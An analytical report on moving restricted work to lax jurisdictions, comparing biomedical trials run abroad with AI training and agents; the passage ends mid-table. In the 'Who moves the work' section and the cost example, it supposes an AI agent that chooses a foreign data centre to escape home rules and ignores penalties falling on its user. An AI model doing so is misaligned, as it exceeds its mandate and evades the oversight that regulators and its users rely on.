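# AI agents and developers moving restricted work to lax jurisdictions: lessons from biomedical research

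## What it means to move restricted work to another jurisdiction

Moving restricted work to another jurisdiction means carrying out in one country an activity that another country forbids or allows only under conditions such as a license or ethics review. Companies have long done this with taxes and financial products, and medical researchers have done it with experiments on people and animals. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can now do the same, and AI agents may be able to as well. These agents are AI systems that use tools, accounts and services to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

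In one hypothetical case, a drug company wants to test a new medicine against a placebo in patients whose disease an existing drug already controls. The ethics committee in the company's own country refuses because half of the patients would go without a working drug. The company then hires a firm to run the same trial in a country where a committee will approve it. In a hypothetical AI case, a company wants to train a model that its own country allows only under licence. It rents computers in a country without that rule and trains the model over the internet, without sending staff abroad. Alternatively, it gives an AI agent a budget and a goal, and the agent rents the foreign computers.

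In both cases, the home jurisdiction is the company's own country, whose rules would normally bind it, and the host jurisdiction is the country where the trial or training takes place. The cases differ greatly in practice, though. A trial needs patients, doctors and usually a local permit, so the host's authorities have some chance of noticing it, and the people who bear the risk live there. Renting computers takes an account and a means of payment, and the people the finished model might harm could live anywhere, including the home country.

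### How law attaches to conduct

The home country's law may still apply after the move, depending on what connects that law to the conduct. International lawyers distinguish between a state's authority to make rules, to judge cases under them and to enforce them. The secretariat of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, described this distinction in a 2006 survey. Enforcement is the most limited of the three because a state's officials may not act on another state's territory without that other state's consent.

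States have far more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The starting point is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which Turkey prosecuted a French national over a collision on the high seas that killed Turkish nationals. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on foreign territory unless a rule permits it, but that states have wide discretion to apply their laws at home to conduct abroad. A parliament may therefore forbid its own companies to run a certain trial or train a certain model anywhere in the world, but its inspectors still need the host government's permission to enter the hospital or data centre.

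States usually base jurisdiction on territory, regulating what happens inside their borders. A state may also claim jurisdiction when one constitutive element of the conduct took place within its territory. A company whose engineers send commands from its home country to machines abroad has arguably done part of the work at home.

A state can regulate its citizens and companies wherever they are because of their nationality, but states use this power unevenly. In criminal matters, common-law countries tend to reserve it for grave offences such as treason and murder. A company can also weaken the link to its home state by setting up a subsidiary under the host country's law to do the restricted work.

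The effects doctrine lets a state apply its law to foreigners acting abroad if their actions have a substantial effect inside its territory. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union (EU) and Japan rely on it against foreign cartels. The doctrine has been more controversial in criminal law, as has the related protective principle, which lets a state act against foreign threats to its fundamental interests, such as its security. Both look better suited to a dangerous AI model than to a drug trial, because the harms of a trial fall mostly on its patients.

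A state can also influence what firms do abroad by controlling access to its market, especially if that market is big. *Whither territoriality?* (Ryngaert, 2014) describes how the EU sets conditions for entry that depend on what a firm did elsewhere, a technique the legal scholar Joanne Scott named territorial extension. For example, an EU directive required airlines to hand over emission allowances for whole flights into and out of European airports, including the miles flown outside European airspace. American airlines challenged this, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice rejected their case on the ground that the scheme applied only to aircraft physically present in a member state. Other governments still protested strongly, and by the time Ryngaert wrote, the EU had suspended the measure pending international negotiations.

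Ryngaert objects that airlines can hardly choose to avoid Europe, so the strictest law displaces the laws of countries with an equal or better claim to regulate. The EU's timber rules partly address this objection because they define illegal timber by the law of the country where the trees grew. Another limit is that a condition on market entry does not affect a firm that does not want to enter the market.

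Funders can set similar conditions. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, does not pay for work abroad that all member states prohibit, according to guidance from the ethics committee at UPC, a university in Barcelona. This bar does not apply if even one member state allows the activity.

A jurisdictional gap exists where the home country's law does not cover the work and the host country either does not restrict it or does not enforce its restrictions. Weak enforcement is common enough that Ryngaert raises it even for timber, noting that rainforest states may have little interest in enforcing their own forestry laws. International law gives lawmakers wide discretion, so many gaps on the home side probably exist because the legislature wrote its rule only for its own territory or because evidence is hard to collect abroad. Fewer probably exist because international law bars the home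 country from regulating the conduct.

### Arbitrage, avoision, evasion and ethics dumping

Regulatory arbitrage is arranging an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while its substance stays the same. The law professor Victor Fleischer says it relies on the gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives the example of Facebook, which had managed the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office, which gave it a low corporate tax rate. Shortly before the EU's new data protection law took effect, the company changed its terms so that its American headquarters, under less strict privacy law, would handle those data. It could do this without having to change the service itself.

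Pollman calls this kind of move jurisdictional arbitrage and contrasts it with categorical arbitrage, in which a firm stays where it is and changes its legal classification. The online music service Pandora did this when it bought a conventional radio station to pay lower royalties. A developer could combine the two, for instance by sending a project abroad and describing it as research.

Avoision is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Pollman credits the word to the legal scholar Leo Katz in 1996, but Ilersic (1979) had already used it in *Tax avoision*, a collection of essays on the blurred line between tax avoidance and evasion. For AI, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, test whether conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. One of their precedents is Japan's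 whaling programme, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. They also mention American defendants who tried unsuccessfully to use patent law's exemption for experiments to protect money-making work.

Evasion differs from avoidance in that it breaks the law. The Oxford English Dictionary, as quoted in The Spectator's *Tax avoidance* (2023), defines tax avoidance as arranging one's affairs to reduce tax "within the law", and tax evasion as reducing it through misstated income or other illegal means. Opening a tax-free savings account is therefore avoidance, while hiding wages is evasion. The British tax authority blurs the distinction by inviting the public to report "tax fraud or avoidance" under one heading.

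Unlike all of these, ethics dumping is judged against an ethical standard, and the conduct may be perfectly legal where it happens. The term entered official use in December 2013 through a European Commission call to fund projects against the practice, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*. The call defined it as exporting "research practices that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". In *Equitable Research Partnerships*, Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2019) credit the term to Yves Dumont, a member of the Commission team that supported their project. Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares (2017) explain in *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries* that the metaphor comes from trade law, where dumping means selling goods abroad below their price at home.

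Schroeder and colleagues distinguish intentional ethics dumping, in which researchers go abroad because their own country would prohibit the work, from an unintentional form, in which they know too little about the place or about research ethics. Poor oversight in the host country makes both worse. *What is ethics dumping?*, a separate article by Schroeder, also includes researchers who accept lower standards abroad because they believe they are helping. A penalty may deter a researcher like the one who took his primate experiments to Kenya to get round British law, but it does little to deter a team that believes a weaker trial is better than none.

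Definitions of ethics dumping vary in breadth. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues list placebo use and lenient ethics committees, but also lower costs, faster recruitment and the greater prevalence of some diseases. They acknowledge that not every practice on their list is unethical. Almost any trial in a poorer country would meet a definition this broad, so figures on trials abroad cannot be used to measure ethics dumping.

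The terms overlap in the invented cases. The placebo trial is regulatory arbitrage if the company chose the host for its rules. It is also ethics dumping, because the home committee had refused the design. It becomes evasion only if the company lied or skipped a required permit. Training the AI model abroad is also arbitrage. It is avoision if lawmakers required licenses to keep dangerous models from existing, since training one abroad defeats that purpose, but not if they only wanted to spare the local electricity grid.

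Plenty of work crosses borders lawfully and does good. Some diseases are far more common in certain countries, and treatments for them need to be tested where the patients are. Schroeder and colleagues, who wrote their book to combat ethics dumping, hold that partnerships between richer and poorer countries can greatly benefit both. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues mention income, scientific development and international recognition as reasons for hosts to take part. Pollman cites the argument that even deliberate arbitrage can prompt useful inventions, or alert lawmakers to a rule that treats similar firms differently for no good reason. A strict home rule may be a bad rule, and the fact that work moved does not show whether anyone was left worse off.

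### Terms from biomedical research

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a group independent of the researchers that reviews a study's plan before the study starts. Among other things, it checks the arrangements for informed consent, which means that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves and what its risks are. Participants can misunderstand a study even when nobody deceives them. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues describe the "therapeutic misconception", in which participants believe that the trial exists to treat them, and suggest that people in poorer countries often join a study hoping to solve a medical problem.

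In a placebo-controlled trial, some participants receive the new treatment and others a dummy treatment, and researchers compare the results. The method is efficient, and few people object to it when no proven treatment exists, but ethicists disagree about using it when one does. Some hold that every participant should get the best proven treatment. Others accept placebos where the risk of harm is low, or where local patients could not have obtained the treatment anyway. Much of the argument over trials abroad is about whether "best proven" means the best in the world or the best available locally.

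The main international text on such questions is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted in 1964. The declaration is not a treaty and has legal force only where countries write its principles into their own rules. It has required review by an independent committee since 1975. The October 2024 revision requires committees in both the sponsoring and the host country to approve international collaborative research, and it does not let local law reduce the declaration's protections. If every country enforced those two provisions, the placebo trial in the invented case could not go ahead, because the home committee had refused it.

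Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is an international standard for designing, running and recording trials on people. It covers consent and ethics review, but much of it concerns whether the data are reliable and whether an inspector can trace them. Drug companies often pay a contract research organisation (CRO) to run a trial, frequently in several countries at once. The company, the CRO and the hospital may then fall under three different legal systems, and it can be hard to establish who chose the location and why.

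### Who moves the work

In AI, a developer, a user or an agent could choose where work is done. A developer moves work when it trains or tests a model abroad, much as a drug company does when it runs a trial abroad. A user might instruct an agent to rent computers or register a company in a country where some restriction does not apply. The agent is then carrying out the user's choice, and the user's intention is as clear as if the user had filled in the forms.

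An agent might also choose the jurisdiction without being told to. Suppose a user asks only for the cheapest way to finish a task, and the agent selects a data centre in a country that lacks the home country's rule. The agent may have chosen the location on price alone, which resembles the unintentional form of ethics dumping, or it may have used the legal difference as a reason. A law that punishes only deliberate circumvention by a person could fail to cover either case.

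The nationality principle covers people, companies, aircraft and ships, but not AI agents, so a regulator relying on it has to find a person or company behind the agent, usually the developer or the user. An AI-run company, meaning a legal entity for which an AI agent makes most of the decisions, has the nationality of whichever country registered it.

The evidence is strongest for developers, weaker for users who instruct agents, and weakest for agents that select a jurisdiction unprompted. Developers sign contracts, file accounts and publish terms of service, so outsiders can sometimes document a move, as they did with Facebook's user data. Yew and colleagues nonetheless found little documentation of firms sidestepping the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and relied on precedents from other fields. Users' instructions to agents sit in private logs, so the evidence about users mostly covers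 what the law permits and what the tools can do. The evidence about agents is mostly indirect and comes from tests in artificial settings and from incidents that involved other kinds of rule-breaking. Biomedicine is most useful for understanding developers, who resemble the sponsors of trials, and has no precedent for an instrument that chooses its own host country.

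## Models of when restricted work moves

A company that faces a restriction at home can comply, give up the work or do it elsewhere. Its choice depends partly on how it expects governments to respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing for the University of Chicago website ProMarket, treat AI regulation as a game in which players move in sequence and try to anticipate one another.

### The game between governments and companies

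The government moves first by deciding whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by invoking the effects doctrine to cover conduct abroad. Finally, a company can leave the country's market. Unlike in tax law, "evasion" here must include lawful moves abroad, since the government would not need to extend its law to catch moves that were already illegal.

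The game can end in four ways. A government may decline to regulate because it thinks the harms are small, enforcement would cost too much, or officials serve the firms they are supposed to supervise (regulatory capture). Companies may comply and adapt their products to the local rules. Some may comply while others evade, so non-compliant products stay on sale. Or companies may withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China rather than accept its censorship laws.

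The order of moves matters because companies look ahead. A company has little reason to comply if it expects the government to tolerate evasion, but it may comply if it expects a crackdown, even if evasion would be cheaper today. Lancieri and colleagues think governments often fail to close loopholes when enforcement requires cooperation across borders or sophisticated monitoring, and enforcing rules against training a model abroad would usually require both. In the invented placebo trial, the home country might respond by disregarding the foreign data when the company applies to sell the drug. If the company expects that, it has much less to gain from a trial abroad.

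### An invented example

The company's side of the game comes down to a comparison. Restricted work moves abroad if:

saving on compliance > set-up cost + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + (chance of losing market access × value of that access)

Suppose a company would save $7 million by avoiding its home country's rules. Setting up the move would cost $2 million. The company estimates a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty and a 10% chance that the home country will shut the product out of a market worth $40 million. All figures here are invented. The table shows what happens as the conditions change.

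| Case | Set-up cost | Expected penalty | Expected loss of access | Total cost | Result (saving of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company arranges the move itself | 2 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 8 | Stays |
| An AI agent arranges the move cheaply | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 6.2 | Moves |
| Same, but losing access is twice as likely | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 10.2 | Stays |
| An agent arranges the move, and the work needs no home market | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | Moves |

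The agent changes the result in the second row only because the numbers were close. Cheaper set-up makes a difference only for work that saves between 6.2 and 8, since work that saves less stays either way and work that saves more would have left without the agent. Set-up costs are probably hardest on small operators, who cannot spread a foreign lawyer's fees over many projects. Tshilidzi Marwala notes in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026) that large multinationals can afford compliance teams for dozens of legal regimes and start-ups often cannot. An agent that handled foreign paperwork cheaply would narrow that gap.

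In this example, the threat of losing market access is a strong deterrent. Once the agent has cut the set-up cost, the home country can keep the work at home by raising the chance of exclusion from 10% to just over 12%. If the work needs no home market, the penalty is the only deterrent left, and its probability would have to rise from 10% to 34%. That would be hard to achieve with a company whose staff and assets have also left. A drug company usually wants to sell in rich countries with strict regulators, but a group that wants a dangerous model for its own use doesn't need a market.

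The comparison also assumes that whoever decides will count every term. An agent told only to minimise costs might count the saving and the set-up cost but ignore the penalty and the lost market, which would fall on its user or developer. It would then compare a saving of 7 with a set-up cost of 0.2 and move the work even in the third row, where the total cost of moving is 10.2.

### The race to the bottom and the Brussels effect

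*Exporting regulatory standards* describes how competition between governments could lead to a "race to the bottom". Strict standards raise production costs, which puts a country's firms at a disadvantage in world markets. Its government then lowers the standards to keep or attract business. Other governments do the same, and all of them may end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. This can happen only if compliance is expensive enough to affect where firms locate, firms are able to move, and governments can't agree on a common standard.

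Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) tested the prediction on environmental policy in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005 and found a clear "race to the top" instead. One possible reason, which Holzinger and Knill (2004) discuss, is that countries can often keep out foreign products on health or environmental grounds, so strict rules hurt their own industries less. They also suggest that cooperation between governments removes the pressure to loosen rules.

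Holzinger and Knill add, following the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, that competition between countries is more likely to raise product standards than lower them. A product standard applies to everything on sale in a country, wherever the maker is. But a process rule, such as one on how to run a trial or train a model, normally covers only work done inside the country, so a company can move the work abroad and still sell the result at home. This makes the environmental record less reassuring for restricted work. Territorial extension addresses the problem by making sale at home depend on how the work was done abroad.

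Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, describes how the EU exports its standards without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They separate a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere because it suits them, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. The de facto effect depends on several conditions:

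- The market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more.
- Multinational firms must dominate the industry. EU chemical rules spread abroad through global companies, but EU metal rules did not, because that industry is mostly regional.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and the regulator must be competent enough to write and enforce them well.
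- Customers must keep buying when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- Making two versions must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition depends on which part of the product a rule affects. A label saying that a machine made a picture is easy to switch off outside Europe. If a rule changes the foundations of a system, a developer that wants a version without the change for other markets has to split the system early and maintain both versions, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. Rules on training would often require such foundational changes, so a developer facing one has good reason to build a single compliant model, unless it leaves the European market.

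Evidence since 2022 is mixed. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had headquarters outside the EU. These foreign companies make up about 3% of the sample, or roughly 100 firms. Many of them may have had to comply, since the Act covers foreign firms whose systems are used in the EU. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats such legal reach as separate from voluntary adoption. Citing the Act in a disclosure is also weak evidence that a company changed its conduct.

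Some other firms challenged EU rules in court, while others made separate versions of their products for Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models there, citing legal uncertainty. The EU has meanwhile eased its timetable. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law signed on 8 July 2026 changed the deadlines for high-risk systems before the original date of 2 August. This could be an early sign of downward pressure, although changing a deadline is a much smaller step than repealing a rule.

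When Lancieri and colleagues extend their game to many countries, the Brussels effect is one of four possible outcomes. Countries may also keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, agree on common rules, or insist on separate national regimes until companies have to build a different product for each. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes the underlying trade-off as one between arbitrage and fragmentation. Common rules among like-minded countries would reduce both, but national rivalry makes such rules harder to achieve.

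The three colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on controlling areas such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate selectively on the rest. They suggest that the executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several American AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. If so, the lax jurisdiction would be the world's largest AI power, which other governments would find much harder to pressure than a small tax haven.

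### Offshore finance and flags of convenience

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects havens for restricted work to multiply, as they did in finance. In one hypothetical case, a firm wants to produce political misinformation for a neighbouring country's election, which its home country may forbid. A holding company in Bermuda therefore runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm. The training data come from a country with weak privacy law, the computers are in a leased data centre in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Every step might be lawful where it happens, and no authority would see the whole chain.

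Nussbaum justifies the comparison by arguing that money and data both cross borders almost instantly. Both are hard to find or seize, investigators need help from several countries, and some governments gain by being lenient. American states compete in the same way, with Delaware seeking company registrations and South Dakota seeking trusts.

Nussbaum argues that AI's dependence on large, conspicuous machines need not keep restricted work from moving, and gives flags of convenience as an example. Large ships are easy to track, but owners register a disproportionate share of them in a few small countries such as Panama and Liberia, while running them from elsewhere, to avoid costly rules on safety, tax and working conditions.

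Visibility alone does not stop arbitrage, but changing jurisdiction is harder for a data centre than for a ship. A ship can change its flag and keep sailing the same routes. A data centre stays on one country's land and uses its electricity, and registering the owner in Panama does not free a site in Brazil from Brazilian law. The owner also cannot easily leave if the host country tightens its rules after construction.

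The largest data centres are also few, because they cost so much. Abiri (2025) cites an OpenAI estimate in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. A government that wants to know where companies could train the biggest models therefore has few places to monitor.

It is harder to see who is using a data centre, since a customer who rents part of one is visible to the operator but not to outsiders. Nussbaum expects governments to enlist technology companies to monitor compliance, as they enlisted banks against money laundering, but warns that enlisting banks has had limited success.

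The comparison with finance also improves as the computing needed for a given task shrinks. Nussbaum conceded in 2023 that the most effective systems were expensive and belonged to large firms with much to lose, but predicted that they would get smaller and spread. Figures that Abiri collects support this. The cost of training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell from $4.6 million that year to $450,000 in 2022. About two thirds of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) released in 2023 were open source. Running or adapting such a model takes only modest rented equipment, which is all the misinformation firm in the invented case would need. The comparison with offshore finance therefore works fairly well for the use of existing models but poorly for the training of the largest ones.

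### Whether regulation drives AI development away

Industry groups often warn that strict rules will send AI work abroad. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that capital and talent will move to more favourable jurisdictions if the United States copies European competition rules. Abiri quotes a 2025 submission to the American government in which Anthropic warned that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". OpenAI told a British consultation that companies choose where to train models partly by how clear the rules are and how easy they are to comply with. Abiri also reports that OpenAI has warned of regulatory arbitrage towards countries with minimal oversight.

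Several of these warnings have little to do with safety rules. Anthropic's warning concerned a shortage of electricity for data centres. OpenAI's British submission was about copyright, and it listed infrastructure costs alongside regulation. Abiri also cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but that evidence stressed access to talent and growth capital. Companies also have an interest in making such threats. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said that the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. According to Hajdari, OpenAI later voluntarily aligned itself with parts of the EU's code of practice, partly to keep its access to the European market.

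In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up. Nagrath also explains that the Act binds any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A developer therefore could not escape the Act by moving its engineers from Paris to Texas while still serving those users. The Act may reduce investment or keep products out of Europe, but it gives developers less reason to relocate the work than a rule that applied only to European laboratories would.

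Abiri disputes what he calls the "low drag" assumption, the broader claim that safety rules slow development enough to matter in an international race. He points out that China has regulated generative AI since 2023, so American firms are not competing against an unregulated rival. He also argues that predictable rules can speed firms up. The American drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Firms that tested financial products under a British regulator's supervision obtained authorisation 40% faster than usual. According to Abiri, a review of 58 studies found that environmental regulation consistently encouraged innovation.

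These examples show that regulation need not be slow, but they do not settle whether AI work would move. Most come from other industries, and they measure speed or innovation rather than location. The firms in the British scheme may already have been stronger than average. A survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation asked institutional investors about digital assets. His account of China also contains evidence on both sides, since a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months, a long delay in this industry. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

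Both sides could be right about different rules. A company is unlikely to move to avoid a modest reporting duty, because moving would probably be more burdensome than complying. But if the work itself were banned, a company that wanted to continue could not lawfully do so at home.

### What the models cannot measure

Deciding between these views would require real values for the terms in the worked example, which no model can supply. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation, and that existing models mostly assume a race with a single winner.

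Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much such a model can depend on its inputs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing they may devote to research would extend it to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition at the level that would make the laboratories race at that speed. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition would produce the assumed behaviour. Gan states that the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

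The direction of the results is more useful than their size. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. A country that restricts AI on its own may face a similar problem, although Gan models laboratories, not countries. The model also implies that moving abroad could save a laboratory far more than the cost of compliance, because a laboratory that expects a great prize for arriving first would pay a lot to avoid a few months' delay.

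Some of the terms can be partly observed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a survey in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the EU's data protection law, though a forecast of privacy spending is only a rough guide to the cost of AI rules. The AI Act sets a maximum penalty of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue for the most serious breaches, but no public figure exists for the probability of paying it, or for the probability that a government would shut a major AI product out of its market. In the invented example, raising the probability of being shut out from 10% to 20% reversed the decision. Biomedicine at least has registers that record where trials take place, so researchers can check whether the work moved even where they cannot observe the costs behind the choice.

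## What trial statistics show about research moving abroad

A company that wants to sell a drug has to tell the regulator where it tested the drug, so approval files give a fairly full record of where the evidence came from. The most detailed American figures are in *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), from the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS). The office reviewed applications that the department's drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved in fiscal year 2008, for both conventional drugs and biologics such as vaccines. About 80% of these applications contained data from abroad, and foreign sites had enrolled about 78% of the participants.

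Both percentages are easy to misread. The 80% is the share of applications (97 of 121) that included at least one foreign site, and only ten applications relied on foreign data alone. The 78% is the foreign share of trial participants, and a few very large trials of biologics raise it. One Swedish trial enrolled almost 83,000 people, more than a quarter of all participants. Without that trial, the foreign share falls to 69%. For conventional drugs alone, it was 57%.

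"Foreign" here means anywhere outside the United States. Western Europe, which is not a lax jurisdiction, supplied 58% of the foreign participants, and Central and South America supplied 26%. Without the Swedish trial, Central and South America would have supplied the most, about 40%, compared with about 35% from Western Europe.

Approval files omit drugs whose makers never applied for approval, and the FDA receives them only after the trials are over. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. A trial that takes place entirely abroad needs no IND, so the inspector general warned that the FDA may not know about some early trials while they are under way. The agency also inspected fewer than 1% of the foreign sites.

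The European Medicines Agency (2013), which evaluates drugs for the EU, counted 897,891 patients in the main trials behind 677 applications from 2005 to 2011. Of these patients, 38.1% were in Europe, 34.1% in North America and 27.8% in the rest of the world. The agency gave no regional totals for trials, because a trial that runs in several countries would be counted several times. The rest of the world includes Japan, Israel and Australia, so 27.8% overstates the share of patients in poorer countries outside Europe.

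Africa supplied 23,165 patients, or 2.6%, and 18,712 of them were in South Africa. The agency counted 1,024 African sites, but it counted a hospital once for each trial it joined, so there were probably fewer separate places. The agency also left out five very large trials that would have hidden the underlying trends. One had enrolled 45,852 people in China, and including it would have made China's total of 8,053 nearly seven times as large.

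### China and the newest counts

More recent figures come from public registers where researchers list their trials. *Registered Clinical Trial Trends in East Asia and the United States*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, draws on a World Health Organization (WHO) platform that pools registers from many countries. Chinese registrations rose from 2,578 in 2014 to 16,612 in 2023, while American registrations rose only from 8,841 to 9,100.

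Estimates of China's share of the world's clinical trials differ by source. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to keep early trials in the United States, reports just over 7,100 trials in China in 2024, or 39% of the world total. Kartal Allen (2026), using figures from the data firm GlobalData, reports that China accounted for a third of the Phase I to III trials that began in the first quarter of 2026. These phases run from the first small safety tests in people to large trials of whether a drug works. According to Yicai Global's *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025*, nearly 14% of China's registrations that year were for trials in more than one region.

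ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, gives the opposite ranking. By 2026 it had listed 192,401 trials in the United States and 51,329 in China since its launch, according to Herald Business. This is partly because Chinese researchers mostly use Chinese registers. Lee and colleagues found that 75% of China's randomised trials in 2023 were domestic trials in local registers, which a search of the American site would miss.

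Registration habits also distort the trend. WHO (2026) notes that more Chinese journals, funders and hospitals now require registration, so some of the growth probably reflects better record-keeping. Its platform lists 31,097 trials for 2025 in the Western Pacific region, which includes China and Japan, and 822 in Africa. Those totals include observational studies, in which researchers give no experimental treatment. The totals will probably rise as late registrations arrive. Late registrations lifted the Western Pacific's total for 2024 from 27,172 to 32,498 within a year.

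Little of the growth in China's trials seems to be work that left other countries. American registrations declined after the pandemic but were still slightly higher in 2023 than in 2014, and only 1.8% of China's randomised trials in 2023 were international, compared with 13.1% of American ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Lee and colleagues called a trial international only if it ran in at least two countries, so a trial that an American company ran only in Shanghai would count as domestic. But most of the growth probably comes from Chinese companies and hospitals testing treatments at home.

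Western Europe has declined more clearly as a trial location. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*, from the research arm of a large CRO, counts one use of a country for each trial with at least one site there. Western Europe still had the largest share of uses in 2025, at 27%, but its use had fallen by 17% since 2019.

### Why trials moved

Registers record where a trial took place, but not why the sponsor chose the country or whether the participants were worse off. A Swedish volunteer with good health care and a Peruvian volunteer with none would count equally toward the total number of foreign participants.

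Lower cost is the most obvious reason to go abroad, and the inspector general's report lists it first. Another is faster recruitment. In the European data, sites outside Europe and North America enrolled an average of 17 patients each, compared with 13 in Europe and 10 in North America. The American data are less clear, because foreign sites enrolled far more people than domestic ones in trials of biologics, but in trials of conventional drugs foreign sites averaged nine and domestic sites eight.

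Future sales also affect where companies run trials. Some countries approve a drug only if the company has tested it on their own population, so a company may run a trial there to meet that requirement. A trial register does not show whether a trial is in a country for that reason or moved there to escape a rule elsewhere.

For *When Experiments Travel* (2009), the anthropologist Adriana Petryna studied how companies choose trial sites, doing fieldwork in the offices of American CROs and at research and public health sites in Poland and Brazil. CRO staff valued "treatment-naive" patients, who have taken few or no drugs for their illness. Many patients in rich countries already take several medicines, which can interact with the new drug and make the results harder to interpret. Poor access to treatment therefore makes a population more useful for research, even if nobody set out to find weaker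 rules. Petryna also described "ethical variability", in which companies and officials adapt ethical standards to local conditions, for example by treating locally available care as the proper comparison for a new drug.

Fieldwork of this kind can uncover reasons that a company would not put in an approval file, but it cannot show how often each reason is decisive. The reasons also tend to occur together. Where few patients can afford existing drugs, a company may find low costs, quick recruitment, untreated patients and weak oversight in the same city, and readers cannot tell from a regional total which of them mattered.

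The effect of lighter rules is easier to see in some early research. According to HHS, doctors in China can start their own trials of cell and gene therapies once they have the interest and the money, while comparable American trials might wait years. HHS acknowledges that this flexibility comes with some loss of oversight and quality control.

### Before and after the EU's trials directive

The best way to isolate the effect of regulation is to study what happened when a rule changed. The EU's Clinical Trials Directive, adopted in 2001, took effect in May 2004. As Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles explain in *The Clinical Trials Directive* (2006), researchers now needed ethical review and permission from a national authority before enrolling anyone. They also had to meet manufacturing standards, follow Good Clinical Practice (GCP) and report changes to the trial. A 2009 critique, *The Unintended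 Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations*, reports that researchers had expected fewer noncommercial trials, and had expected companies to move trials to less developed countries to avoid the extra cost.

Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, tracked trial applications from 2001 in the six EU countries that authorised more than 500 trials a year on average. Applications grew by an average of 5.0% a year in Italy, where academic researchers drove the increase, and by 2.5% in Spain. Growth in two large countries under the directive is hard to reconcile with trials generally leaving Europe. But all six countries had to adopt the directive, so the study has no unaffected group to compare them with. Each country also rewrote its trial law, which may have changed what counted as an application.

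Trial applications can rise or fall sharply without any change in EU law. *Clinical Trial Authorisation* reports that French drug-trial applications fell by 23%, from 928 to 713, between 2015 and 2017, when the directive had been in force for more than a decade. A fall in applications also does not show that the trials moved abroad, because a university hospital with no foreign partner may abandon its trial instead.

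The European Medicines Agency's figures allow a rough comparison with a region outside the directive. Patients usually entered a trial one to five years before the company applied to sell the drug. Applications from 2005 therefore mostly cover patients recruited before the directive took effect, and those from 2011 cover patients recruited after it.

| Region | Patients, 2005 | Patients, 2011 | Sites, 2005 | Sites, 2011 |
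|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (EU and close partners) | 37.0% | 31.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
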